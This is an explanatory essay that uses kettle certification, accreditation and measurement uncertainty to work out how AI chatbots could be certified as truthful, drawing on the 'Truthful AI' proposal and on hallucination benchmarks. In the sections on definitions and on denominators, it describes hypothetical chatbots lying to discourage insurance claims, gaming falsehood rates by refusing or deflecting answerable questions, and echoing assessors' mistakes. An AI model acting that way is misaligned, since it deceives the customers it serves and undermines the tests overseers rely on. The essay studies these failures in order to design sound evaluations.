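# Certifying AI truthfulness: what can be borrowed from laboratory accreditation, certification marks and surveillance audits

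## How conformity assessment works, and the proposal to certify truthful AI

Conformity assessment is the work of showing that a product, service, process or organisation meets written requirements. For a kettle, it can involve a laboratory that measures how hot the handle gets, a company that issues a certificate based on that measurement, and a body that checks whether the laboratory and the company are competent. Most of the system grew up around manufactured goods. In 2021 a group of researchers, most of them at the University of Oxford, proposed a new kind of certificate, for artificial intelligence (AI) systems that avoid stating falsehoods. Much of what such a certificate would need already exists in some form for kettles, where it is easier to understand.

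### From a requirement to a certificate

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, publish the common vocabulary of conformity assessment. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines a requirement as any stated need or expectation, whether in a regulation, a standard or a technical specification, and it can be detailed or general. Requirements can apply to almost anything, including products, services, designs, data sets, people and even claims. According to ISO's introductory page, *Conformity assessment*, ISO does not issue certificates itself, so anyone who wants one has to go to an outside certification body.

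An invented requirement for electric kettles might be that the handle stay below a stated temperature while the water boils. The first step in checking this is sampling, which means choosing the kettles to test. It matters who chooses, because a manufacturer can pick good ones. A testing laboratory then boils water in the chosen kettles, measures the handle temperatures by a written procedure and reports them. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, testing means determining a characteristic of the object, which here is the temperature of the handle. The laboratory's role is to supply this measurement, though it may add an opinion on whether the kettle passes.

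The report goes to a certification body, where a reviewer considers the results and how the laboratory obtained them, including whether it tested the right samples and used a method that suited the requirement. An excellent measurement of last year's model, for example, is no use. The review leads to a decision on whether, in ISO/IEC's terms, the evidence has demonstrated that the kettle meets the requirement. A good kettle can therefore be refused because there is too little evidence. After a positive decision, the body issues its statement, the certificate, whose scope for the kettle would be a model number, perhaps a factory, and the edition of the standard that the laboratory used.

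The manufacturer will go on making kettles for years after certification, while its suppliers, materials and staff change. The certification body therefore keeps checking, perhaps by buying kettles from shops and having the laboratory repeat the measurement, or by visiting the factory. These repeated checks, which keep the certificate valid, are called surveillance. If the kettles no longer meet the requirement, the body can temporarily suspend the certificate for all or part of its scope, or withdraw it. The rules for what to test and how, who decides, and how often to check again make up a certification scheme. The scheme's owner may be a government authority, a trade association or the certification body itself.

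The organisations in this chain must also meet standards. Cofrac, the French accreditation body, lists which standard applies to each kind of laboratory or certifier. Accreditation bodies themselves follow ISO/IEC 17011.

| Organisation | Its part in the kettle's certificate | Standard for the organisation itself |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer (the supplier) | Makes the kettle and applies for the certificate | None in this chain; the product standard applies to the kettle |
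| Testing laboratory | Measures the handle and reports the result | ISO/IEC 17025 |
| Certification body for products, processes and services | Reviews the evidence, decides, issues the certificate, carries out surveillance | ISO/IEC 17065 |
| Certification body for management systems | Audits how the manufacturer runs its operations | ISO/IEC 17021-1 |
| Accreditation body | Checks the laboratory and the certification bodies | ISO/IEC 17011 |

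A management-system certificate covers how an organisation is run, including whether a manufacturer keeps records, trains its staff and follows up complaints as a standard requires. It is easily mistaken for a product certificate, but a well-run factory can still make kettles with hot handles if the design is bad. This distinction matters for the certificates AI companies already hold.

### Who signs, and who checks the signatory

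The manufacturer could also sign a statement itself, without a certification body. ISO/IEC call this a declaration, and NIST, the US standards agency, lists it as a supplier's declaration of conformity. Certification is a statement by a third party, someone who is independent of the supplier and has no interest in the product as a user.

A declaration and a certificate can rest on identical evidence. A manufacturer may pay a first-rate outside laboratory for the test, but if the manufacturer signs the statement itself, the result is still a declaration. Hiring a consultant doesn't make the supplier's own checks independent either, because ISO/IEC count an outside firm's work as the supplier's when the firm acts for the supplier and under its control. An AI developer that pays a firm to test its model, directs the testing and then announces that the model meets some standard has therefore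 made a declaration, however good the firm is. The declaration may well be true, but readers have only the developer's word that somebody assessed the evidence fairly.

Buyers and their representatives can also do their own assessments. ISO/IEC include consumer organisations in this class because they act for users. Regulators who enforce consumer protection law are included for the same reason, though most people would think of a regulator as neutral.

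A third party's signature is worth something only if the third party is competent and honest, and accreditation is meant to establish that. An accreditation body attests that a laboratory or certification body is competent, impartial and consistent in performing specific activities. For example, a laboratory accredited for measuring surface temperatures is not accredited for electrical insulation until assessors have examined that work too.

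Accreditation is thus only indirect evidence about a kettle. The accreditation body has not tested the kettle itself, and a competent laboratory can still get a measurement wrong. The accreditation body is not responsible for the requirement either. If the permitted temperature is high enough to burn a child's hand, a certified kettle can burn a child even when everyone in the chain has done their job properly.

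Nobody can accredit an AI model, because accreditation applies to organisations that assess things, and a model is a thing they assess. A certification body could certify a model, based on tests by an accredited laboratory. The confusion is understandable, because ISO and IEC once defined accreditation more loosely, in terms that would have fitted the certification of persons equally well. They confined it to conformity assessment bodies in a 2004 note, which still appears, struck through, in the marked-up text of ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020). Laboratories that test language models often use another language model to mark the answers true or false. That second model is part of the laboratory's equipment, so any accreditation would belong to the laboratory, which chose the model and is responsible for its mistakes.

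### How accreditation bodies recognise one another

An accreditation body may draw its authority from a government, from contracts or simply from the market's acceptance, but no higher body accredits it. Instead, accreditation bodies assess each other against ISO/IEC 17011 in peer evaluations, and those that pass sign a mutual recognition arrangement. UKAS, the United Kingdom's accreditation body, explains that signatories accept reports and certificates from one another's accredited bodies as technically equivalent. The Singapore Accreditation Council's *Mutual Recognition Arrangement (MRA)* says each signatory must also make sure that the laboratories and certifiers it accredits conform to their own standards, such as ISO/IEC 17025 and 17065. The arrangement reduces repeated testing, and the Swiss Accreditation Service's *The accreditation network* gives the example of a Swiss test report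 that South Korea or the United States can accept without a second test.

Two international organisations, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), ran these arrangements until the end of 2025. They had agreed in 2019 to form a single body, and Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) replaced them both on 1 January 2026. According to Global ACI's letter to regulators, *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026), ILAC and IAF still formally exist so that their marks stay protected, and accredited bodies may keep using those marks until about January 2029. Global ACI's *Newsletter* of November 2026 gives 1 May 2027 as the target date for launching the new mark.

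Global ACI's membership was incomplete when it started. DAkkS (2026), the German accreditation body, sent only observers to the April 2026 meeting in Prague. It had filed a letter of intent, but Germany was waiting for changes to Global ACI's statutes before deciding whether to join. DAkkS also points out that, despite the slogan "accredited once, accepted everywhere", recognition follows only where a law or a contract refers to the arrangement. Global ACI offers regulators and buyers a model clause for this purpose, which calls for accreditation "for the relevant standard and scope". A regulator who wanted to use the clause for truthful AI would first need a truthfulness standard to name in it.

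### The proposal to certify truthful AI

In *Truthful AI* (2021), Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argued that society should hold AI systems' statements to a stricter standard than people's. They suggested that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are roughly statements that a system should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. One of their examples is a medical insurance AI that wrongly tells a patient that an expensive and effective treatment is not covered. A patient who believes it may go without the treatment. If patients learn to distrust the system, they also lose the benefit of its true answers, because they cannot tell which answers are true.

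The first of the proposal's two main parts is certification before deployment. Evaluators examine the system as a whole and certify it only if it meets the standard. This makes the system's truthfulness visible to users and gives evaluators a chance to catch failures before the public encounters them. In a voluntary version, developers would display the certificate in the hope that customers would prefer certified systems. In a mandatory version, every system in a given domain, such as an app store, an industry or a country, would have to comply.

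Adjudication comes after deployment. Somebody reports a statement, and adjudicators rule on whether that statement, or the system as a whole, falls short of the standard. They might impose a penalty or revoke the certificate.

Conformity assessment bodies already check whether claims are true. ISO/IEC call this verification and define it as "confirmation of truthfulness" through objective evidence. It can apply to a claim about past events or results, such as a company's account of last year's emissions. Adjudication is similar, since it also checks a particular statement against evidence. Certifying a chatbot is a much more unusual task, because the certifier has to vouch for how the system will answer questions that nobody has asked yet.

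The main reason for wanting both certifiers and adjudicators is that certifiers depend on test questions, and Evans and colleagues saw two difficulties there. Conversations with human testers are slow and expensive. Automated testers are cheap but may behave differently from real people, so a system could be truthful throughout the test and still state falsehoods to its users. Adjudicators avoid this problem because they judge statements made in real use, but they need good records of each statement and its context, and they have to get through a great many cases.

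Adjudicators who rely on complaints, however, will tend to miss the falsehoods that people find most believable, and those may do the most harm. In the insurance example, a patient who believes that the treatment is not covered has no reason to complain. As a partial remedy, Evans and colleagues suggested that evaluators could search the first few hundred conversations after launch, with the users' consent, even if nobody had reported anything. They also suggested organisations that would try to elicit falsehoods from deployed systems and publish the results, much as consumer groups do with products.

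The proposal says that combining certification before launch with adjudication of complaints afterwards "might be attractive", but that either could stand alone if the other proved too costly. The case for having both seems stronger than that wording suggests, at least where a false answer can deprive someone of medical care, because testing before launch can catch falsehoods that no customer would notice, and complaints can raise questions that no tester thought of. But certifiers who do not know how to evaluate a new kind of system could hold it back, and adjudicators who rule on individual claims could become censors.

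The proposal is less detailed than the kettle's certification on surveillance, the certifier's own programme of repeated checks. Evans and colleagues only outlined it, as the search of early conversations and occasional audits of companies to make sure that the deployed system is the one the certifiers saw. They also left open who the evaluators would be. They might be new organisations, departments of the large platforms, existing standards bodies, or something decentralised like Wikipedia. Evans and colleagues wanted early experiments in tightly defined domains to help settle such questions.

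### An insurance chatbot

In an invented case of that kind, a health insurer puts a chatbot on its website, running on a language model rented from an AI developer. Customers ask whether their policy covers physiotherapy after a knee operation, how much of a bill they must pay themselves, or when the deadline is for sending in a claim. At most 2% of the chatbot's factual answers may be false. This figure is arbitrary, and Evans and colleagues expected the acceptable level to differ between domains and become stricter as the technology improved. Customer service is a sensible place to try such a requirement because they thought it was one of the few settings where testers might be able to behave just like ordinary users.

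In theory, the chain carries over easily to a chatbot. A laboratory asks the chatbot questions, a judge (a person or another AI model) marks each factual answer true or false, and the laboratory reports the share that were false. A certification body reviews the report and decides whether to issue the insurer a certificate. The certification body repeats the test from time to time. A customer who gets a wrong answer can take it to an adjudicator.

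No two kettles are exactly alike, so a kettle certification scheme has procedures for judging all of them from a few samples. It has less need to account for differences in use, because people do much the same thing with every kettle. Every copy of a given chatbot version is identical, but customers' questions vary endlessly, and the developer can replace the version overnight. The chatbot's certifier therefore needs procedures for varied use and sudden change. Customers would learn little from a certificate with only "at most 2% false" on it.

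Such a customer would first want to know what the laboratory measured, including whether it counted a half-true answer as false and whether it counted "please call our helpline" as an answer. The customer would also want to know how certain the result is, since a chatbot that errs more often than the limit allows can still pass a short test by chance. It matters who did the testing, who signed the certificate, and whether either of them depends on the insurer for business. The choice of questions matters too, because accurate answers about dental check-ups are poor evidence of accuracy about cover for a rare cancer. If the developer has changed the model since the test, the customer needs to know which version the certificate covers and how long to rely on it.

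## What "truthful" would have to mean for a test to measure it

A laboratory that reports the temperature of a kettle's handle has to know which part of the handle to measure, and how long after the water boils. Two laboratories that put their probes in different places will report different numbers, and neither will have made a mistake. Metrologists, the scientists who study measurement, use the term "measurand" for the exact quantity a test should measure. A good kettle standard defines the measurand in writing before testing begins.

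The insurance chatbot's 2% limit does not yet define a measurand. It leaves open what makes an answer false, where one answer ends and the next begins, and how to score "I don't know". The same chatbot can pass or fail depending on the rules the scheme sets for these.

### Truthful, honest, calibrated and faithful

Suppose a customer asks an insurer's chatbot how many physiotherapy sessions the policy covers after a knee operation. The insurer cut the number from twelve to nine in January, but nobody updated the benefits summary that the chatbot consults, so it answers "twelve". The answer is not truthful, because it is false. It is still faithful, meaning that it agrees with the source document, because the summary lists twelve. The chatbot was probably also honest, meaning that it said what it believed, if a chatbot can have beliefs at all, since nothing in its documents gave a different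 number.

An answer can also be truthful but dishonest. If a chatbot believed the summary but said "nine" to discourage a claim, it would have lied, even though its answer happened to be true.

Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right, so it can't be measured from a single answer. If the chatbot says a hundred times that it is 60% sure and is right sixty of those times, it is perfectly calibrated, even though forty customers got a wrong answer.

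Evans and colleagues chose to set standards for truthfulness largely because an assessor can check it without knowing what the system believes. A developer who wanted to hide dishonesty could build a system whose beliefs nobody can read. A rule that required only honesty could also encourage false beliefs, because a system rewarded in training both for honesty and for stating a convenient falsehood may come to believe the falsehood. An insurer could get much the same result by hand, by leaving in place an outdated summary that keeps claims down.

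Large systems raise a further problem. Evans and colleagues give the example of a company spokesperson who sincerely repeats something her colleagues know to be wrong. She has not lied, but the company has misled the public. Similarly, in a chatbot where one component searches the documents and another writes the reply, there may be no single part whose belief matters, but anyone can still check whether the reply is false.

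They meant narrow truthfulness, which requires only that a system avoid stating falsehoods. A broadly truthful system would also be clear, open about the limits of its knowledge and careful not to mislead with true statements, but they thought this version too vague for a standard. Under the narrow version, "your plan covers physiotherapy" is truthful even if the customer needs approval first and the chatbot doesn't mention it. A certification scheme for insurance chatbots could partly fix this by including the approval requirement in the correct answer, so that a bare "yes" counts as incomplete.

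### How to judge a falsehood negligent

Assessors and AI systems do not always know what is false, so Evans and colleagues define a negligent falsehood by how likely a statement was to be false and whether an AI system could have recognised this.

The assessors judge how likely a statement is to be false using everything known about the matter, including facts that emerged after the system made the statement. When judging negligence, they consider only what the system could easily have found out and what its developer or owner should have given it, so the insurer's neglected benefits summary is no excuse.

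An AI system's own limits don't excuse a false statement either, because if they did, companies could escape penalties by deploying weak systems. Evans and colleagues suggest comparing the statement with other AI systems' statements in the same situation. In their example, a sales system claims that a hat blocks almost all ultraviolet light when it blocks only one kind, UVB. If nearly all other sales systems would have described the hat more accurately, or said "I don't know", the claim was negligent. The comparison fails if every system in the trade has the same incentive to exaggerate, and it requires a trade with many different systems.

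They offer an alternative for such cases. Assessors score each statement's accuracy between 0 and 1, and so does a set of benchmark AI systems trained to predict the assessors' scores. A statement is negligent if both scores fall below a threshold. The standard rises as people replace the benchmark systems with better ones.

That moving threshold suits adjudicators, who have to decide whether somebody deserves a penalty. It suits a certificate less well, because a chatbot whose answers never changed could meet the requirement one year and miss it the next. A patient who goes without treatment after a false answer is also harmed just as much if every other chatbot would have made the same mistake. For the 2% limit, it seems better to count every false answer, negligent or not, and leave negligence to the adjudicators.

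Either way, someone has to interpret the answers. "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true if "biggest" means highest, but false if it means largest by volume. Evans and colleagues would score both readings and weight each by how likely a listener is to understand the sentence that way. They would split a long answer into separate claims and judge each in the context of the others. Judging "You will have your money in about two weeks" requires a tolerance, which the insurance scheme could set in advance at, say, three days early or late.

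On disputed questions, such as the effect of minimum wages on employment, they propose penalising overconfidence and allowing hedged statements. A system could even say that the Earth seems flat to it, provided it added that almost every scientist disagrees. They expected developers to leave out endless caveats because users would dislike them. A laboratory cannot rely on that pressure from users, because its testers are not customers, and a chatbot that puts "probably" before every answer might never state a falsehood. The scheme therefore needs its own rule for hedges. One workable rule would treat "physiotherapy is probably covered, but please check" as a non-answer, because the customer still has to check.

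### Choosing the denominator

Suppose a laboratory asks the chatbot 1,000 questions, four in each of 250 conversations. The chatbot answers 800 and declines 200. Each answer makes three claims. Eighteen answers contain one false claim each, and each of those answers is in a different conversation.

| False answers as a share of | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | 18 ÷ 2,400 | 0.75% |
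| All questions | 18 ÷ 1,000 | 1.8% |
| Questions answered | 18 ÷ 800 | 2.25% |
| Conversations | 18 ÷ 250 | 7.2% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 18 ÷ 218 | 8.3% |

All five figures are accurate, and two of them are under 2%. Evans and colleagues mention falsehoods per claim, per word, per question and per conversation as possible measures, and warn that a system can improve its rate per claim by adding obvious truths to its answers. The insurer's requirement applies to factual answers, so the relevant figure is 2.25% and the chatbot fails.

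The chatbot could pass next time just by declining more questions. If it declined another hundred, and six of the eighteen false answers were among them, its rate would fall to 12 in 700, or 1.7%. A chatbot that referred every question to the helpline would never state a falsehood. Evans and colleagues recognised this, and wanted developers to aim for truthful systems that also say something useful. A certificate would therefore need to include both the falsehood rate and the share of questions answered, with a minimum for the share answered.

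Testers already have to decide how to count refusals. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed some questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, under the company's protective policies. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that included the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. A customer who types a question into a website wants to know about the whole service, including any substitute model, so the insurer's certificate should cover all of it.

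### What a wrong answer should cost

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, so guessing can only raise a model's score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this helps explain why models still produce plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations, after training meant to reduce them. Of the ten widely used benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

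Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, *t*, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the system's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Multiplying this by (1 − *t*), which is positive, leaves *p* − *t*. Answering therefore beats abstaining exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1 point, and a threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

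The size of the penalty can decide which of two systems looks better. The cautious chatbot in the invented test got 782 answers right and 18 wrong, and declined 200. Suppose a second chatbot gives the same 800 answers but guesses at the other 200 and gets 60% of those right, ending with 902 right and 98 wrong.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Cautious chatbot | Guessing chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary accuracy) | 782 | 902 |
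| 1 (*t* = 0.5) | 764 | 804 |
| 3 (*t* = 0.75) | 728 | 608 |
| 9 (*t* = 0.9) | 620 | 20 |

The guesser gets almost 10% of its answers wrong but still wins under a penalty of 1, because guesses that are right 60% of the time raise its score on average. Only a large enough penalty removes its lead.

Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does, but they consider this impractical for general tests because harm depends on the application and its users. This is much easier in a certification scheme for one kind of chatbot, where both are known. The scheme's designers could weigh the harm to a patient of a wrong answer about cover against the burden of calling the helpline, and set the confidence threshold accordingly. The threshold need not be 98% to match the 2% limit. A well-calibrated chatbot that answers whenever it is more than 90% sure will be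 nearly certain of most of its answers, so its average error may be far below 10%.

Kalai and colleagues also argue for stating the threshold in the question itself. If the penalty for errors is hidden, developers have to guess how cautious their systems should be. Stating it also lets a laboratory vary it and see whether the system becomes more cautious as the penalty rises. The researchers call the right response "behavioral calibration", and an assessor can check for it without asking the system for percentages.

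### What current tests measure

Tests of short factual answers are the closest existing match to the insurer's requirement. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes one from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative publications and filtered out those that were too easy or had more than one defensible answer. The models had no search tools and were told that abstaining was better than answering wrongly.

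Another AI model then marks each answer correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, so "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so each incorrect answer carries a penalty of 1. The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions the tested model did not get right, as in the last row of the denominator table above.

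That second measure is easy to misread. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had a hallucination rate of only 26% when the test came out, and Jackson and colleagues classed it as relatively reliable. But it answered only 16% of the questions correctly and got about 22% wrong (26% of the remaining 84%). An older version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard listed MiniCPM5-1B, another small model, with the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. A model can reach such a low rate by hardly ever attempting a question it would get wrong. The net score has a similar weakness. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that abstained every time would have scored 0 and come fourth among the 36 models they tested.

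Models have improved since then. The best net score in 2025 was 4.8. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46, even though this version dropped questions that had become too easy. It has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and each model takes it once, still without tools.

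Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, at 68%. Subtracting its net score from this leaves 22% wrong, so it gave wrong answers to more than two thirds of the questions it did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate is 11%, which, combined with its net score, implies that it got about 59% right and between 4% and 5% wrong. Its errors make up between 5% and 7% of the questions it answered, depending on how many answers were partly correct. The leading model on this test would therefore have missed the insurer's limit. This result is weak evidence about the chatbot, which answers easier questions with the policy at hand.

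SimpleQA Verified, which Google researchers published in 2025, also consists of about a thousand short factual questions. They built it by cleaning up an earlier OpenAI test, partly because some of that test's reference answers were wrong. TruthfulQA, from 2021, used questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. It mattered because larger models at the time often did worse on it, having learned more of people's false beliefs.

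Faithfulness needs a different kind of test. In the grounding part of Google's FACTS suite, a model receives a long document and a request, and AI judges check whether the document supports everything in the answer. They also reject answers that avoid the request, so a model can't do well by saying very little. A legal test that Artificial Analysis runs with the company Harvey is stricter about errors. It has 120 private tasks, and work that meets every other criterion gets no credit if it contains a material statement that the source documents don't support. Tests like these suit a chatbot that answers from policy documents better than a quiz without tools does. But none of them would catch the error about the twelve physiotherapy sessions, because the outdated summary supports that answer.

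MASK, a 2025 test from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, measures honesty. Testers first ask a model a question neutrally to find out what it believes. They then ask again in a setting that gives it a reason to say something else, such as a role as a company's press officer, and compare the two answers. A model that is sincerely mistaken passes. An insurer could put similar pressure on its chatbot by instructing it to keep claims down, so a laboratory might run the same questions with and without that instruction. A gap between the two sets of answers would be worrying even if the falsehood rate stayed under 2%.

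Artificial Analysis (2026) also tests calibration, in an index for models that make decisions. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 100. Right answers score above 50 and wrong ones below, and greater confidence moves the score further from 50. Two of the tests in the index now word the "I don't know" option in ten different ways. The insurance scheme could use the same precaution, since a chatbot may have learned to decline when it sees one familiar phrase.

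### What the answer key rests on

A laboratory's thermometer is believable because somebody has compared it with a better one, which was compared with a better one still, and so on up to a national institute that maintains the temperature scale. Each comparison is recorded, with a stated uncertainty. This unbroken chain of calibrations from a result back to an agreed reference is called metrological traceability.

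A material can often serve as the reference when no instrument can. For example, a medical laboratory can buy frozen blood serum whose cholesterol content a national institute has established. The serum is a certified reference material, and its certificate gives the value, its uncertainty and its traceability. If the laboratory measures the serum and gets a different number, it knows that something is wrong with its method.

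No national institute maintains a reference standard for truth, but parts of the chain have counterparts. The simplest is an answer key with sources. For the question about physiotherapy, the key would give the answer "nine", the policy clause it comes from, and the dates when that clause applies. An outsider could then check the entry. The chain for this question is short, and it ends in a contract, which is a much firmer reference than most factual questions have.

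The insurer should not decide what an ambiguous clause means, because it wrote the policy and benefits from a strict reading. The scheme could ask several independent specialists in insurance law, who would answer separately before comparing notes. If they disagree, the question is unfit for a test with a 2% limit, and the scheme should either remove it or accept both answers. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because specialists with the same training can make the same mistake.

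The stated uncertainty is the hardest part to imitate, because answer keys contain errors. When Artificial Analysis (2026) updated its factual test, it revised questions that were ambiguous or erroneous, although an agent had filtered the originals for ambiguity. With a limit as low as 2%, a chatbot that never errs will use up half its allowance if 1% of the key is wrong, and will probably fail if 3% is wrong. A worse chatbot that learned from the same mistaken source as whoever wrote the key would get credit for repeating the mistake.

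A scheme could measure how often the key is wrong by having specialists who had not seen it work out a random sample of the answers afresh, and then publish the error rate. If they found no errors in 600 answers, the scheme could say with 95% confidence that the key's error rate was below about 0.5%. The judge needs a check too, since its mistakes add to the uncertainty of the result. The scheme could check it against a set of chatbot answers that specialists had already marked, much as the frozen serum is used to check a medical laboratory.

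Unlike serum, which keeps for years in a freezer, an answer key for health insurance goes out of date whenever the insurer changes the policy. It would need an expiry date and someone with the money to renew it.

### Whether a standard can require more than credibility

Even with a good key, the scheme compares answers with what the assessors believe, not with the truth itself. Some critics of truthfulness standards conclude that a certificate can only require credibility, meaning that a system rarely says anything its assessors would call clearly false. The easiest way to earn such a certificate is to train the system to satisfy the assessors. A system trained this way will also learn their mistakes, and the word "truthful" on the certificate will encourage people to believe them.

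Certifying a kettle raises the same problem in principle, because the laboratory certifies a thermometer reading and nobody can measure the temperature without some instrument. People accept the reading because the reference is independent of the manufacturer and the size of the error is known. So the objection does not rule out certification, but it is strongest where the assessors' opinion is the only reference. It is a strong objection to certifying answers about minimum wages as truthful, and a much weaker one to certifying answers about the terms of a contract. It is also a good reason to print "agrees with the policy wording, as independent specialists read it" on the certificate instead of "truthful".

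The critics also worry that a narrow standard may shift the harm from false statements to misleading true ones. A chatbot with an incentive to discourage claims could say that many patients recover well with exercises at home. This may be true, but a customer could still conclude that the policy does not cover physiotherapy. If the certificate has made customers more trusting, they may be easier to mislead this way.

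Evans and colleagues propose a defence called truthfulness amplification, in which the system is asked about its own earlier answers. A customer might ask, "Would an independent auditor say that you have misled me in this conversation?" If auditors have a public record of such judgements, an assessor can catch a false "no". Customers will rarely think to ask, because people who have been successfully misled don't suspect it, but a laboratory can ask every time. It could also have volunteers read the chatbot's answers, ask them what they now believe about their cover, and mark those beliefs against the policy. That would cost more than marking answers, but it would expose the trick with the home exercises.

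In *AMA on Truthful AI* (2021), an online question session with Cotton-Barratt, Evans and colleagues, one of the proposal's authors agreed that misplaced trust was a real danger. But the author put the burden of proof on those who would leave a problem unsolved for fear of complacency, and thought it usually better to fix the first problem and then deal with the one that follows. This is a fair general rule, but it is less reassuring about an insurer, which saves money whenever a customer fails to claim. For insurance chatbots, testing what readers come away believing therefore seems worth the expense.

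### When the model knows more than its assessors

Evans and colleagues wanted assessors to understand any important topic at least as well as the systems they assess. If assessors cannot check a system's claim, they can penalise the system, in which case users lose the benefit of its better understanding, or assume the claim is correct, in which case the system is free to lie.

It is no longer safe to assume, as it was in 2021, that a group of human experts given enough time would outperform AI on almost all questions. The questions in AA-Omniscience are hard enough that only a specialist should know the answer, and Fable 5.1 gets about two thirds of them right across all 42 topics, which no single assessor could do from memory. Assessors can still look things up, and for most questions about a health insurance policy that is enough. But a strong model may work out how six clauses and two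 amendments interact more accurately than the tired specialist who wrote the answer key.

The natural response is to allow appeals. Evans and colleagues would let the developer, and the AI system itself, present evidence for a disputed statement, and would treat many rulings as provisional. In a laboratory test, though, one-sided appeals would bias the result. The insurer will contest answers the judge marked false but not those wrongly marked true, so every correction lowers the falsehood rate. To correct this bias, the laboratory would have to re-examine a random sample of the answers marked true as carefully as it re-examines the contested ones.

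Evans and colleagues saw two ways to assess claims that no human can check even with time and documents. Assessors could verify that the developer had trained the system by a method known to produce truthful systems, or they could use AI systems they already trusted to assess it. The first approach requires a training method that stays reliable where nobody can check the answers. The simplest hope is that a system trained to answer checkable questions truthfully will do the same with uncheckable ones, but they thought this very unclear. The second approach requires a system already known to be truthful, which raises the same question of how to establish that.

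## Measurement uncertainty and the pass or fail decision

Suppose the insurance scheme has defined a false answer and the laboratory has a good answer key. The laboratory collects 2,000 factual answers from the chatbot, and the judge marks 28 of them false, a rate of 1.4%. The scheme's limit is 2%, but it applies to everything the chatbot tells customers, and another 2,000 answers might have included 35 false ones, or 45. The judge may also have marked some answers wrongly. The laboratory therefore has to estimate how far 1.4% could be from the true rate, and the scheme needs a rule for deciding whether the chatbot passes when the true rate is uncertain.

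### The uncertainty budget

Laboratories that measure lengths and temperatures follow the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM). Piano (2026), in *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty*, explains the guide's central distinction between error and uncertainty. Error is the difference between the measured value and the true value. A laboratory usually can't know the error, because it doesn't know the true value, but it can estimate the uncertainty, which describes how large the error could reasonably be.

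It starts by listing everything that could make the result wrong. For each source it estimates a standard uncertainty, which is a standard deviation and so describes the typical size of an error from that source. Some of these estimates come from the scatter of repeated measurements (the GUM's "Type A"). The rest come from other information, such as a calibration certificate, a manufacturer's specification or an expert's judgement ("Type B"). The finished list is the uncertainty budget. If the sources are independent, the laboratory combines them by adding their squares and taking the square root:

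*u* = √(*u*₁² + *u*₂² + …)

For the kettle, repeated readings of the handle might contribute 0.3 °C of uncertainty and the thermometer's calibration 0.4 °C. Together they come to √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 °C, which is less than their sum because independent errors sometimes cancel. Laboratories usually double this figure to get the expanded uncertainty, *U*, which gives a range with about 95% confidence. The laboratory would report a handle measured at 58 °C as 58 ± 1 °C.

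A budget also shows where more work would help. Taking four times as many readings would halve the first component, but the combined uncertainty would only fall from 0.5 °C to 0.43 °C. Most of the uncertainty comes from the thermometer, and a thermometer that reads low will read low every time. Piano calls this a systematic error. Averaging does not reduce it, so the laboratory has to find it by comparison with a reference, correct for it, and enter any remaining uncertainty about the correction in the budget.

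In the chatbot's test, asking more questions is like taking more readings with the same thermometer, where the thermometer is the judge that scores the answers. Questions are easy to add, so testers are tempted to add more without also checking the judge.

### The luck of the draw

If the answers are independent, the standard error of a rate *p* measured on *n* answers is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 28 false answers in 2,000 this is 0.26 percentage points. Only an excess of falsehoods matters to the limit, so the laboratory can calculate a one-sided 95% upper bound by adding 1.645 standard errors to the measured rate. The bound is about 1.8%, and the chatbot passes. (This formula is slightly generous when falsehoods are rare. An exact calculation gives 1.9%, still a pass.)

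AI developers rarely reported error bars when *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) set out formulas for them. Miller asked testers to treat their questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population, and to report a standard error beside every score. He also warned that questions often come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, so a model that misunderstands one passage may get several questions wrong.

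Insurance questions come in groups too. If one line of the benefits summary is out of date, the chatbot may answer every question about that benefit wrongly. Suppose the 2,000 answers fall into 125 groups of 16, and answers within a group have a weak correlation of 0.1. The variance is then 1 + 15 × 0.1 = 2.5 times as large, so the 2,000 answers give only as much information as 800 independent ones. The standard error rises to 0.42 points and the upper bound to about 2.1%, so the chatbot now fails with the same 28 false answers.

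A variance 2.5 times larger means a standard error about 1.6 times larger. This is within the range Miller found when making the correction on three real tests, where the standard error grew by factors of 1.1, 1.9 and 3.05.

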